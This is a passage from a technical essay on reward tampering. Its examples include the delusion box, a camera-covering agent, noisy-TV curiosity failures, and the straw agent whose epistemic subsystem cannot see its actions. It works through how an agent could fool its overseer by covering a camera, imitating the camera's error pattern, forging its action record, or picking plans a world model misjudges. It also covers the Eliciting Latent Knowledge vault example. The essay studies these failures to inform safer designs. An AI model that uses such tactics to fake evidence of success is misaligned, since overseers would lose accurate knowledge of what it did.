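Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which estimates the probabilities of intended behaviour and of cheating from the time step, the state of the grid and the agent's action. The reward is the difference between the two probabilities. The best version produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have learned too little either to cheat or to behave as intended.

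MONA's success can't be credited to judging actions alone, because the method also shortens the agent's planning. Blocking the camera increases the agent's reward only when the agent scores again later, so an agent that looks one step ahead has little reason to do it, whatever the evaluator sees. Short-sightedness doesn't fully explain the success either, since Farquhar and colleagues report that cheating can return if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes.

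Short-sightedness also doesn't help when a single action brings an immediate gain. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) notes that short-sighted agents trained on approval still have an incentive to tamper wherever one action can greatly inflate that approval, though they have no incentive to travel to such a place. Similarly, a short-sighted tomato agent standing next to the bucket would step under it, because the reward rises at once.

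### What small environments cannot show

These experiments were designed to make an exploit easy to find, so they provide little evidence of how often a capable system would discover one in a complicated setting, or how well it would hide what it was doing. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that simple gridworlds lack the problems that come with complex tasks, and that passing a set of tests does not prove a system safe.

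Results can differ even between similar puzzles. In DoorKey without the button, some of Metoyer's agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key to collect the bonus, and at one growth rate 18 of 20 runs ended this way. No KeyCorridor runs ended this way. Africa and Ting warn that larger language models might resist inflating their grades or inflate them more subtly. A model that understood its situation might also inflate grades that earned no reward, if it expected them to influence whether people deployed it.

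Most of these experiments also lack an epistemic subsystem that an agent could deceive. A fixed formula counts the tomatoes or adds up the needs. The results are therefore better evidence about reward-seeking agents than about Demski and Garrabrant's straw agent.

### The missing comparison

The evaluators differ in whether they see actions, but they also differ in much else.

| Experiment | What the score depends on | Does it read the agent's actions? |
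|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | How many tomatoes look watered | No |
| DoorKey and KeyCorridor, free button | The needs, and whether and when the agent solves the puzzle | No |
| DoorKey, charge for pressing | The same, minus the charge | Yes, the press |
| Self-grading, Control and Honest | The answer, checked against a reference | Yes, the answer |
| Self-grading, Selfgrade | The model's grade | Yes, the grade |
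| Camera Dropbox, ordinary learning | Outcomes, using a camera the agent can block | No |
| Camera Dropbox, MONA | The overseer's view of an action in its current state | Yes |

A direct test would keep the agent, the reward rule and the planning horizon fixed, and vary only whether the epistemic subsystem receives a record of the agent's actions. No published experiment appears to do this, although one may exist under another description. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies learners whose chosen actions are changed before they take effect, but it does not vary what an evaluator sees. Leike and colleagues found a related effect in a task with an off-switch, where Rainbow is indifferent to interruptions only if it learns from the action carried out rather than the one it chose. This result concerns the learner's own record of its actions, and the task involves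 no false observations.

The test could use two versions of Heath's learned overseer, both seeing only the camera's picture and one also receiving the list of moves. Just removing the action from the existing overseer's inputs would probably change little, because it also sees the full grid, including any block in front of the camera. The agent would need to plan far enough ahead for blocking the camera to be worthwhile. If it blocked the camera less often under the action-blind overseer, that would be evidence for hiding actions. If it blocked the camera more often, that would support the commenter who called the straw agent's blindness to actions its bigger flaw.

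## Why predicting well differs from learning about the world

A test of action-blind and action-informed overseers would also need a rule for scoring their beliefs. An epistemic subsystem could aim to predict its observations, to seek observations that surprise it, or to learn which environment it is in. These aims often go together. For example, learning how a machine works also helps someone predict what it will do. But an agent with a delusion box can achieve one aim without the others, such as by making its observations easy to predict without learning which environment it is in.

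### Three scores for one reading

Suppose the agent takes action a after history h. Its best prediction is the most probable observation, so its expected prediction accuracy is

A = maxₒ ρ(o | ha).

The surprise of an observation is −log₂ ρ(o | ha), measured in bits. An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. The average surprise is the Shannon entropy:

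H = −Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · log₂ ρ(o | ha).

Both formulas concern only the observation. Expected information gain also needs an unknown x that the observation might reveal, such as the state of the room. It is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about x before the observation, minus their average entropy afterwards. An equivalent formula is easier to use here:

I = H − Σₓ P(x) · Hₓ.

Hₓ is the entropy the observation would still have for an agent that already knew x, so the formula subtracts the unpredictability that has nothing to do with x. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) traces the idea of using the result to choose actions to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956.

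With the lens open, the camera shows "good" half the time, so the reading has an entropy of 1 bit. The camera errs one time in ten, so an agent that already knew the state of the room would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reading. The reading therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the room.

The picture always produces "good", so the reading has no entropy and carries no information about the room. If the picture is replaced with a cover that shows "good" or "bad" according to a fresh coin flip, the reading has one bit of entropy. Knowing the state of the room doesn't help predict the reading, so the information it carries about the room is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

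| What the camera shows | Best accuracy in predicting the reading | Entropy of the reading | Information about the room | Best accuracy in guessing the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.9 |
| The picture | 1.0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |

An agent that wants accurate predictions prefers the picture, and one that wants information about the room prefers the open lens. An agent that wants surprise is indifferent between the open lens and the coin flips for the first reading only. If the room doesn't change and the camera's errors are independent, then after one "good" reading through the open lens, the agent expects another with probability 0.82, and the entropy of the next reading falls to 0.68 bits. A coin flip still has 1 bit of entropy, so the surprise-seeking agent covers the lens.

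These figures assume that the agent knows what is in front of the camera. The formula calculates bits from the agent's model of the camera, so an action-blind learner that assumes the camera is showing the room would wrongly credit each coin flip with 0.53 bits. When the coin came up "good", its belief that the room was good would rise to 0.9, as it would after a real reading. But the coin agrees with the room only half the time, so its guess about the room would be no more accurate than before.

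### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau offered the delusion box comes from a family of designs. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. Early versions give less probable observations higher scores. The "Square" version uses −ρ, and the "Shannon" version uses −log₂ ρ, the surprise defined above. Ring and Orseau's agent applies the Square rule to a whole history, so its utility is −ρ(h).

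Rewarding improbable observations works if every possible environment is a deterministic program. Each program then fixes its own observations, so the only source of surprise is the agent's uncertainty about which program is running. In the earlier table of four camera programs, a reading through the open lens eliminates half of the prior weight, so it gives the agent one bit of information about which program is running. Of that bit, 0.53 bits are about the room and 0.47 bits are about whether the camera made a mistake.

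This way of counting goes wrong with coin flips. To represent them with deterministic programs, the agent needs a separate program for every possible sequence of flips. Each flip eliminates half of the remaining programs, so the agent gains 1 bit per flip for as long as it watches, even though it learns only which random sequence came up.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that a different agent does not count noise as information. The change has two parts. An environment may now assign probabilities to observations, so "a fair coin" can be a single hypothesis. The agent also maximises expected information gain instead of entropy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set the two goals side by side. For a single observation, and in the notation used here,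 their definitions amount to

entropy-seeking: −Σₒ ρ(o) · log₂ ρ(o)

information-seeking: Σᵥ w(ν) · Σₒ ν(o) · log₂ [ν(o) / ρ(o)]

Here ν is a possible environment, w(ν) is the agent's current belief in it, and ν(o) is the probability it gives to observation o. The information-seeking score is high when the environments give the same observation very different probabilities. Every environment gives each face of the coin a probability of 0.5, so the average ρ is also 0.5, the ratio is 1, and its logarithm is 0. For the live camera, one room gives "good" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, and the score is 0.53.

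*AIXIjs* (2017), a program that runs scaled-down versions of these agents in a browser, includes a demonstration in which they start in a grid next to a tile that produces random observations. The Shannon and Square agents stop exploring and watch the tile indefinitely, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores the grid normally.

Leike and Hutter found that entropy-seeking can fail even without noisy observations, when some environments may stop producing output. In their example, action α has a 10 percent chance of returning an observation, which would reveal which of two environments the agent is in. Action β has a 50 percent chance of returning an observation, but it is the same in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it. The entropy formula gives α a score of 0.43 and β a score of 0.5, so the agent chooses β. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one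 fixes this, raising α's score to 1 and lowering β's to 0.

In deterministic computable environments, both agents eventually do as well as the best possible policy, each by its own measure. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. This matters for a delusion box because an agent deciding whether to uncover a lens needs to know what it would see if it did.

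Hibbard objected that designers want agents to do more than gather knowledge. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a design by Tor Lattimore that seeks information while there is enough left to learn and otherwise maximises reward. This makes it a better explorer than AIXI, but while maximising reward it has the same reason to use a delusion box as any other reward-seeking agent.

### Where information gain falls short

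An agent that doesn't know a coin is fair will watch it for a while. An exercise solution from EPFL, a Swiss university, works out how quickly its interest should fade. The agent estimates the probability of each outcome from how often it has occurred, starting with a small imaginary count for each. Surprise is one minus the probability the agent gave the outcome, and information gain is the total change in its estimates. If the agent starts with a count of one for each face and has seen both faces equally often in n flips, its surprise at the next flip is 0.5, however large n is. Its information gain is 1/(n + 3), which is 0.33 for the first flip and about 0.01 after a hundred.

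The choice of x causes a more serious problem. The information-seeking agent seeks information about which environment it is in, and the state of one room is only a small part of that. Suppose the cover over the lens is a screen that shows, without error, the state of another room that the agent knows nothing about. The screen provides 1 bit of information about the environment and the open lens provides only 0.53, so the agent covers the lens. It knows which room it is looking at, so it isn't deceiving itself, but it stops learning about the room its designers care about.

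*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares rewards for exploration in a setting where an alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays off. In play mode, it doesn't get this answer, but its display keeps showing random digits and colours that follow a known rule. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

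Agents rewarded for surprise choose play at any discount rate. Agents rewarded for information gain choose inspection if they discount the future or plan over a finite period. If they add up their gains forever without discounting, both modes earn an expected total of 2 bits, because an agent that listens forever loses its uncertainty on average. This tie is misleading because an inspecting agent knows the answer from the start, while an agent in play mode that has heard only silence can never rule out that the alarm will ring later.

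Viteri and colleagues also show that how an agent measures its learning can matter. If there are sixteen equally likely worlds, described by four yes-or-no facts, one action might reveal all four facts at once, while another reveals three of them one after another and never reveals the fourth. Measured by information gain, the first action earns 4 bits and the second 3. If the reward is instead the total change in the agent's probabilities, the first action earns only 1.875, because one world moves from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen move from 1/16 to 0. The second earns 3, because each fact it reveals produces a change of 1. The agent therefore prefers the second action, which teaches it less but changes its probabilities more times. Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain avoids this problem when the set of worlds is finite and every world has some prior probability,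 because a policy that strictly explores more always scores higher.

### The noisy television

Engineers encountered the problem with rewarding surprise long before the theory of knowledge-seeking agents was developed. A reinforcement learner may receive its reward only at the end of a long task, so it needs another reason to explore. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learner for errors in its predictions, reasoning that it makes most of them in unfamiliar places. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the difficulty with random environments soon became apparent. A television showing static never becomes predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors might watch it forever.

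Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. A predictor received the current observation and the agent's action, and the agent's reward was the predictor's error in predicting features of the next observation. One version collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games, even though points did not count toward its reward. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would have preferred to return to the start.

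Burda and colleagues tested how a television affects curious agents in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. With curiosity added, they usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

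The predictor in this experiment is action-informed, so its input shows when the agent has changed the channel. It still cannot predict which channel will come up, so the error and the reward remain. The agent can produce this reward whenever it is near the television, much as the camera agent can cover its lens with coin flips. Burda and colleagues point out that the same attraction can arise without true randomness if the learning algorithm is weak or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

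Random network distillation (RND), an attempted fix, rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised neural network that takes the observation as input. The network always gives the same output for the same observation, so a familiar picture stops earning reward even if its arrival was unpredictable. This helps with a television that has a few channels but not with one that never repeats an image. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in which the agent carries its television through a maze and can choose at any moment to see a new image of white noise. RND gave its highest rewards for watching the television. Adding a memory of past surprises made the agent watch less often, but the television still attracted it most.

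Noise can distract an agent without making it fail. In an experiment from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room contained noise that the agent could not influence. The noise reduced the success rate of an RND agent by about 11 percent and that of SGCRL, a method that learns by trying to reach a goal, by about 8 percent. Their exploration differed much more: the RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as SGCRL did, and it covered 91 percent of the possible states, many of which differed only in the noise, compared with 36 percent for SGCRL. Counting distinct observations would therefore have made the distracted agent look like the better explorer.

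The noisy-television problem remains a standard test for new methods. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) proposes a way to make agents spread their visits widely, but states that the method is poorly suited to noisy televisions. Rewarding information gain would solve the problem in principle, but the agent would then have to maintain probabilities over possible environments. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the usual methods for doing this require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games.

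An alternative that takes less computation is to reward learning progress, the reduction in prediction error, which Schmidhuber also suggested in 1991. Static brings no lasting improvement in prediction, so it should stop earning reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a version of this reward in a grid of 900 cells, where half the cells always show the same pattern and the rest show a new random pattern on every visit. But rewarding learning progress has the same weakness as rewarding information gain, because a cover that displayed an endless series of learnable patterns would earn the agent reward without revealing anything about the room.

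### The dark room

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent sets its box to return the same observation forever. Critics of Karl Friston's free-energy principle have long argued that it implies similar behaviour in animals. The principle, which comes from neuroscience, holds that living things persist by minimising surprise, in the technical sense of −log p. They can do so by revising their beliefs to fit the world or by changing the world to fit their beliefs. Active inference is the theory of behaviour built on this principle. The critics ask why organisms that minimise surprise don't find a dark, silent room and stay there.

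In 2012 Thornton, Friston and Clark presented the problem as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. In *Controlled optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answered a new version of it from Sun and Firestone. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in a 2024 book. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook on the theory, Lundh (2026) thinks that Godfrey-Smith's criticism is misdirected.

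Defenders give two replies, the first being that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an organism's states, H[S], from their entropy given its model, H[S | m]. Evolution has given humans a model in which they are fed, warm and active, so being shut in a dark room would be very surprising to them. Animals that evolved in caves have a different model and stay in the dark.

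This reply works only if some expectations stay fixed despite experience. A learner that updated all of its expectations would find the dark room strange on the first day and normal after a month. The expectations that keep people out of dark rooms therefore act more like preferences than predictions. This makes the objection easy to answer, but surprise minimisation then explains little until someone specifies which expectations are fixed.

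The other reply is that organisms plan ahead and act to reduce future uncertainty. Friston's example is that the first thing a person does on entering a dark room is turn on the light. Active inference captures this with a quantity called expected free energy, which the agent tries to make as low as possible. A common form for an action a is

G(a) = −I − Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · log₂ P(o),

where I is the expected information gain and P(o) is the probability that the agent's fixed expectations give to observation o. The information term rewards turning on the light. The other term rewards observations that the agent prefers.

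Under this formula, an agent with no preference between "good" and "bad" camera readings leaves the lens open, because the open lens offers 0.53 bits of information and the picture offers none. If its fixed expectations instead give "good" readings a probability of 0.9, the open lens has an expected free energy of 1.21 and the picture 0.15, so the agent covers the lens. It does so whenever that probability is above about 0.68. Curiosity can therefore get an agent out of a dark room but may not stop it from faking an observation it strongly prefers. If the agent's preferences were about the state of the room instead, covering the lens would not help satisfy them, and the information term would favour leaving it open.

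The information term can also have no effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) starts from a result by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries about models in which causes add together and errors follow bell curves of fixed width. In such a model, an action can change what the agent expects to see but not how much it expects to learn, so curiosity cannot favour one action over another. The 2026 paper shows that curiosity affects the choice of action again if the sensor's quality depends on the state of the world and the agent's actions can change that state. Covering a lens with coin flips is an action of this kind, since it raises the camera's error rate from 10 percent to 50 percent. Curiosity discourages it only if the agent's model includes that change. If the model assumed an error rate of 10 percent whatever the agent did,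 the expected information gain would be 0.53 bits for both the open lens and the coin flips, and curiosity would give the agent no reason to leave the lens open.

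## What the epistemic subsystem believes when the action is hidden or shown

An agent whose model leaves out the effect of a cover will misjudge how much it can learn from its camera. The same omission is more harmful in the straw agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe, because that agent also uses its beliefs to measure its success.

### Shah's objection to the straw agent

Demski and Garrabrant connect the conflict between the straw agent's two subsystems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone tries to raise it. The instrumental subsystem gets no direct feedback about the room, only an estimate of the room's state, which it can raise by improving the room or by interfering with the evidence. The designer wants it to do the task, but has in effect asked it to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing the task.

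Demski and Garrabrant's written description doesn't specify what the epistemic subsystem receives. Rohin Shah took it that the subsystem can't see the agent's actions, and objected in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, which Demski and Garrabrant posted in November 2018.

Most of Shah's comment is about his doubt that the parts of an agent would compete at all, since a part can pursue a subgoal without pushing it to the limit. When he writes a post, for example, he tries to write a good one, but he doesn't compress every sentence until it is as informative as possible. He suggests this may be because the subgoal has a time limit, or because he checks any unfamiliar strategy against his wider goals. An instrumental subsystem that made the same check would compare covering the lens with what the whole agent wants before trying it.

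Shah then adds his "nitpick", that "the epistemic subsystem doesn't get to observe the actions that the agent is taking". He calls it a nitpick because it doesn't affect the general argument that parts with different goals may compete, whatever each can see. But it matters more than the rest of the comment for the question of whether to hide actions.

### The covered camera with and without a record

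Neither Shah nor Demski and Garrabrant work through an example. The following calculation is not theirs, but applies Shah's remark to the covered camera.

Let the instrumental subsystem's utility be the probability that the epistemic subsystem assigns to the room being good. As before, the room is good with probability 0.5, and an uncovered camera is right nine times in ten. Shah's claim is about distinguishing delusion-box behaviour from good behaviour, so the example also needs a good action. Suppose the agent can instead repair the room, which always works and leaves the camera uncovered.

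Start with an action-blind subsystem that assumes the lens is always open. It believes the room is good with probability 0.9 after a "good" reading and 0.1 after a "bad" one. Leaving the lens alone produces each reading half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. Covering the lens guarantees a "good" reading and earns 0.9. Repairing the room earns only

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82,

because the camera will sometimes show "bad" even though the room is now good. The agent does better by faking a good room than by making one.

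It might seem that the epistemic subsystem only needs to be less trusting. Suppose it still can't see the action but knows that the agent covers the lens with probability c. A good room then produces a "good" reading with probability 0.9(1 − c) + c, and a bad room does so with probability 0.1(1 − c) + c. By Bayes' theorem, the belief after a "good" reading is

b = (0.9 + 0.1c) / (1 + c).

This falls from 0.9 when c is 0 to 0.5 when c is 1. A "bad" reading can come only from an open lens, so it still lowers the belief to 0.1. Covering the lens yields b, and leaving it open yields the average of b and 0.1. Since b is never below 0.5, covering is better at every value of c, by 0.4 when c is 0 and by 0.2 when c is 1.

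If the instrumental subsystem covers the lens more often because it gains from doing so, and the epistemic subsystem raises its estimate of c to match, c climbs to 1. The epistemic subsystem then ignores the "good" reading and correctly believes that the room has an even chance of being good. But the agent has lost the use of its camera, so the probability of guessing the state of the room correctly, which is 0.9 − 0.4c, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5.

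The instrumental subsystem can't gain by uncovering the lens, either. The epistemic subsystem would not know, so a "good" reading would still earn 0.5, a "bad" one would earn 0.1, and the average would drop to 0.3.

An action-informed subsystem applies a different rule to each action. If the record shows "cover", the belief stays at 0.5. If it shows "leave", the belief becomes 0.9 or 0.1, with an average of 0.5. If it shows "repair", the belief is 1 whatever the camera shows.

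| Epistemic subsystem | Leave the lens | Cover the lens | Repair the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-blind, assumes the lens is open | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Action-blind, thinks the agent covers it half the time | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Action-blind, thinks the agent almost always covers it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Action-informed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The action-blind rows leave out the possibility that the agent repaired the room. Including it would change the figures but not which action is best. When the action is hidden, the belief can depend only on the reading, so the best action is whichever one guarantees the most favourable reading. No amount of general suspicion changes this, because it lowers the value of a "good" reading equally whether the agent faked it or earned it. Shah's point therefore holds on these assumptions, and the flaw is more serious than "nitpick" suggests.

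### Preferring not to know

The action-informed agent neither gains nor loses by covering the lens, because beliefs that follow Bayes' theorem have to average out to the belief the agent started with. The agent can raise its expected belief only by changing the room, not by collecting or avoiding evidence.

The tie can break if utility is not equal to the belief. Suppose the instrumental subsystem counts its task as done whenever the belief is at least 0.4. Covering the lens keeps the belief at 0.5, so it always succeeds, while looking succeeds only half the time. The agent therefore covers the lens, even though its epistemic subsystem knows that the lens is covered. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, covering never succeeds and looking still succeeds half the time, so the agent looks. Showing the action to the epistemic subsystem prevents a false belief, but the agent can still have a reason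 to avoid evidence that could lower the belief.

A utility that rewards correct guesses about the room favours looking by 0.9 to 0.5. This preference comes partly from the utility rather than the record of actions. If someone checks the guesses against the actual room, looking has the same advantage for an action-blind agent. The record matters when nobody can check and the instrumental subsystem has to rely on the epistemic subsystem's confidence. An action-blind subsystem that assumes an open lens is 90 percent confident after any reading, real or faked, so covering the lens does not reduce its confidence. An action-informed one is 90 percent confident after a real reading and 50 percent confident after a faked one. Hibbard's related reason for letting utility depend on actions is that an agent could not otherwise take its own inability to observe into account.

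### Seeing an action without understanding it

In the calculation, the record contains the word "cover" and the epistemic subsystem knows what covering does. A real record might instead list several thousand motor commands that together put a picture in front of the lens.

Suppose the subsystem sees such an entry and gives probability p to its being harmless, meaning that the camera still shows the room. It then has the same problem as the action-blind subsystem, with 1 − p in place of c, and its belief after a "good" reading is

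(1 − 0.1p) / (2 − p).

At p = 0 this is 0.5, and the instrumental subsystem gains nothing by fooling the epistemic one. It rises to 0.54 at p = 0.2 and 0.63 at p = 0.5. If the epistemic subsystem has any doubt about whether the action was harmful, the instrumental subsystem can gain by fooling it, as long as the instrumental subsystem knows the answer itself. To the extent that the epistemic subsystem doesn't understand an action it sees, the action is still hidden from it.

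*Eliciting latent knowledge* is largely about this problem. In its diamond vault example, an AI system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. The judges are action-informed, since they see the actions as well as the footage. They can follow some of the simpler sequences, but many are too complex, and one of those might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Extra cameras would help, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* seeks a solution that doesn't depend on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all.

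The example is frustrating because part of the system has the missing information. The predictor can predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robbery only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. An obvious remedy is to train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions using those calculations. The designers would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as clumsy tampering by a weak AI.

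Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The other infers what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and reports that. Their answers differ only when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. In that case, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe, because a person would think so. Giving it the list of actions doesn't help, since it interprets the list no better than a person would.

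This is a worst-case argument, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* does not claim that training would produce the second reporter. It does show that a system can contain a complete record and an accurate prediction while the part that judges success is still wrong.

### Keeping the record honest

AIXI's history contains its actual actions by definition, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box changes only observations, so nothing in that setting can falsify the record of actions. A physical agent must store its record of actions somewhere, and that record reaches the epistemic subsystem through a wire or a file, much as the camera's reading does.

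If the agent can cover the lens and enter "leave" in the record, a subsystem that trusts the record will respond to the "good" reading with a belief of 0.9. If the subsystem knows that some entries are false, it must again estimate how often the agent covers the lens. As before, the agent gains from forging at every level of suspicion, until the record and the camera are both useless. The advantage of showing actions therefore depends on the record being harder to alter than the camera. Many designs could seemingly achieve this, for example by copying each command before it leaves the agent, but it is an engineering requirement and does not follow from the argument.

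Such a copy also records only what the agent tried to do. If the agent orders its arm to repair the room and the arm jams, an epistemic subsystem that treats the "repair" command as proof of a good room will be wrong, even though nothing has deceived it. The subsystem needs to allow for failed actions, as the office robot's state estimator did by giving each attempted move a 10 percent chance of going the wrong way.

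### Robustness to relative scale

An epistemic subsystem that understands nearly every action can still be easy to fool if the instrumental subsystem can search for the exceptions. Suppose the epistemic subsystem misjudges one plan in a thousand, and the misjudged plans look unusually good. An instrumental subsystem that considers ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. If it considers ten thousand, it will almost certainly find a misjudged plan and choose it.

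A design that avoids this weakness is robust to relative scale, a term Garrabrant introduced in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant add an example from image generation, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Each normally improves by competing with the other, but if one gets too strong, the training signal disappears and training can fail.

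*Robustness to Scale* distinguishes this from robustness to scaling up, where a design keeps working as the whole system becomes more powerful, and robustness to scaling down, where it at least fails gracefully when the system is weaker than planned. The straw agent could pass a test in which both subsystems improve together, but fail as soon as one gets ahead. Garrabrant expects large differences in capability to appear quickly, because he thinks AI is still near the start of its growth. He wants designers to know when they are relying on a balance between subsystems, though he doesn't treat a lack of robustness as fatal.

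An experiment with robot-style planning shows how such an imbalance can look in practice. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied world models, neural networks that predict what follows from a sequence of actions. These models are action-informed because they receive every planned action. A separate planner tries out sequences and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

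In one task, an agent has to go through a door to reach the other room. The planner samples 300 sequences, narrows its search towards the best 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran its plan in a simulator after every round, on 148 problems. The proportion of plans that worked rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predictions became more favourable throughout. Of the problems the planner had solved at some point, 52 percent were no longer solved at round 30, because it had replaced working plans with failing ones that the model rated higher.

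Allowing only actions within the range of the training data reduced that loss from 52 to 37 percent. The remaining failures came from ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicted. Scores based on the model's predictions were little better than chance at telling good plans from bad ones. The model saw the whole plan, so its errors did not come from hidden information.

The effect varied across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. On the door task, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. When they corrected the labels and trained the model further, success rose to 0.82. The experiment has no action-blind model for comparison, so it measures how far a model that sees actions falls short,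 but not how much seeing them helps. The planner also relies on a forecast, whereas the straw agent relies on a belief formed after the event. Observing the agent on the wrong side of the wall would expose the model's mistake, but covering a lens removes the evidence needed to correct the error.

Making the model more accurate reduces the number of exploitable errors but may not eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, such as the set of all ways of mixing actions with different probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy exactly as the environment does and cases in which all policies are equally good.

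The proof uses a geometric argument about small changes to the probabilities of an agent's actions. The predicted value and the real value each rise fastest in a particular direction. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises the predicted value and lowers the real one. A planner that follows the prediction closely enough can end up making that change.

This theorem guarantees that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that an agent will find it or that the mistake will be serious. A model might misrank two policies that are almost equally good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker form of exploitation, which ignores small enough errors, and shows that an agent can avoid it by planning over a short enough horizon. In the camera case, the epistemic subsystem can understand the agent's actions only approximately, and the approximation has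 to stay accurate enough under any search the instrumental subsystem can run.

A comment under *Robustness to Scale* is ambivalent about the relative-scale requirement because designers can often get strong empirical evidence. The test that Tian and colleagues devised provides this kind of evidence, and they suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first check of whether a planner loses solutions as it searches longer. However, the test works because the simulator shows whether each plan succeeded, and a designer who needs the camera can't check the room that easily.

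Demski and Garrabrant advise that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its intelligent parts without a strong account of why it always can. They also warn in a footnote that an epistemic subsystem might cause trouble if it gets too strong. Garrabrant's example, described earlier, is a subsystem that distorts its beliefs to gain control. So giving the epistemic subsystem unlimited power isn't enough to handle a strong instrumental subsystem, at least if the epistemic subsystem has a goal of its own.

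### Working out a hidden action

Observations can also carry information about the actions that led to them, so the distinction between action-blind and action-informed is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In the camera example, a "bad" reading proves that the agent left the lens open, while a "good" reading makes it more likely that the agent covered it. If the agent covers the lens half the time, a "good" reading raises the probability that it did so this time from 0.5 to 0.67.

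Tian and colleagues found a case in which such traces reveal part of what the agent did. Their models predict one state for every five actions. In a task where the agent moves between two rooms, they trained a small network to infer the five actions from the states before and after. It recovered the sum of the actions almost perfectly, but its estimates of the individual actions were no better than always guessing the average, because many different five-step routes connect the same two points.

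They used this to improve the planner by adding a check that estimates the total movement from the states the model predicts and penalises a plan whose actions don't add up to it. On the door task, this raised success after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.76 without changing the world model. The check needs both the planned actions and an estimate of what happened, so a subsystem that could only infer actions, with no record to compare them with, could not run it.

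An action-blind subsystem can infer from a long series of readings that the lens is covered, if the fake readings never contain errors. Suppose the room stays the same, the camera's errors are independent, and the lens is either open or covered for the whole series, with equal probability. The first two "good" readings raise the subsystem's belief in a good room to 0.64. Each further "good" reading lowers it, because a working camera should make a mistake about once in ten readings. After ten "good" readings in a row, the probability of a cover is 0.85 and the belief in a good room is down to 0.57. After fifty, the belief is back to almost exactly 0.5.

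A more capable instrumental subsystem would copy the errors too. It could replace the picture with a screen that shows "bad" at random one time in ten, which produces the same pattern of readings as an open lens pointed at a good room. The action-blind subsystem can't tell a good room from a bad room behind the screen, however many readings it collects, and its belief that the room is good settles at about 0.67. An action-informed subsystem that knew about the screen would stay at 0.5 throughout.

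## Utility and reward computed from actions as well as observations

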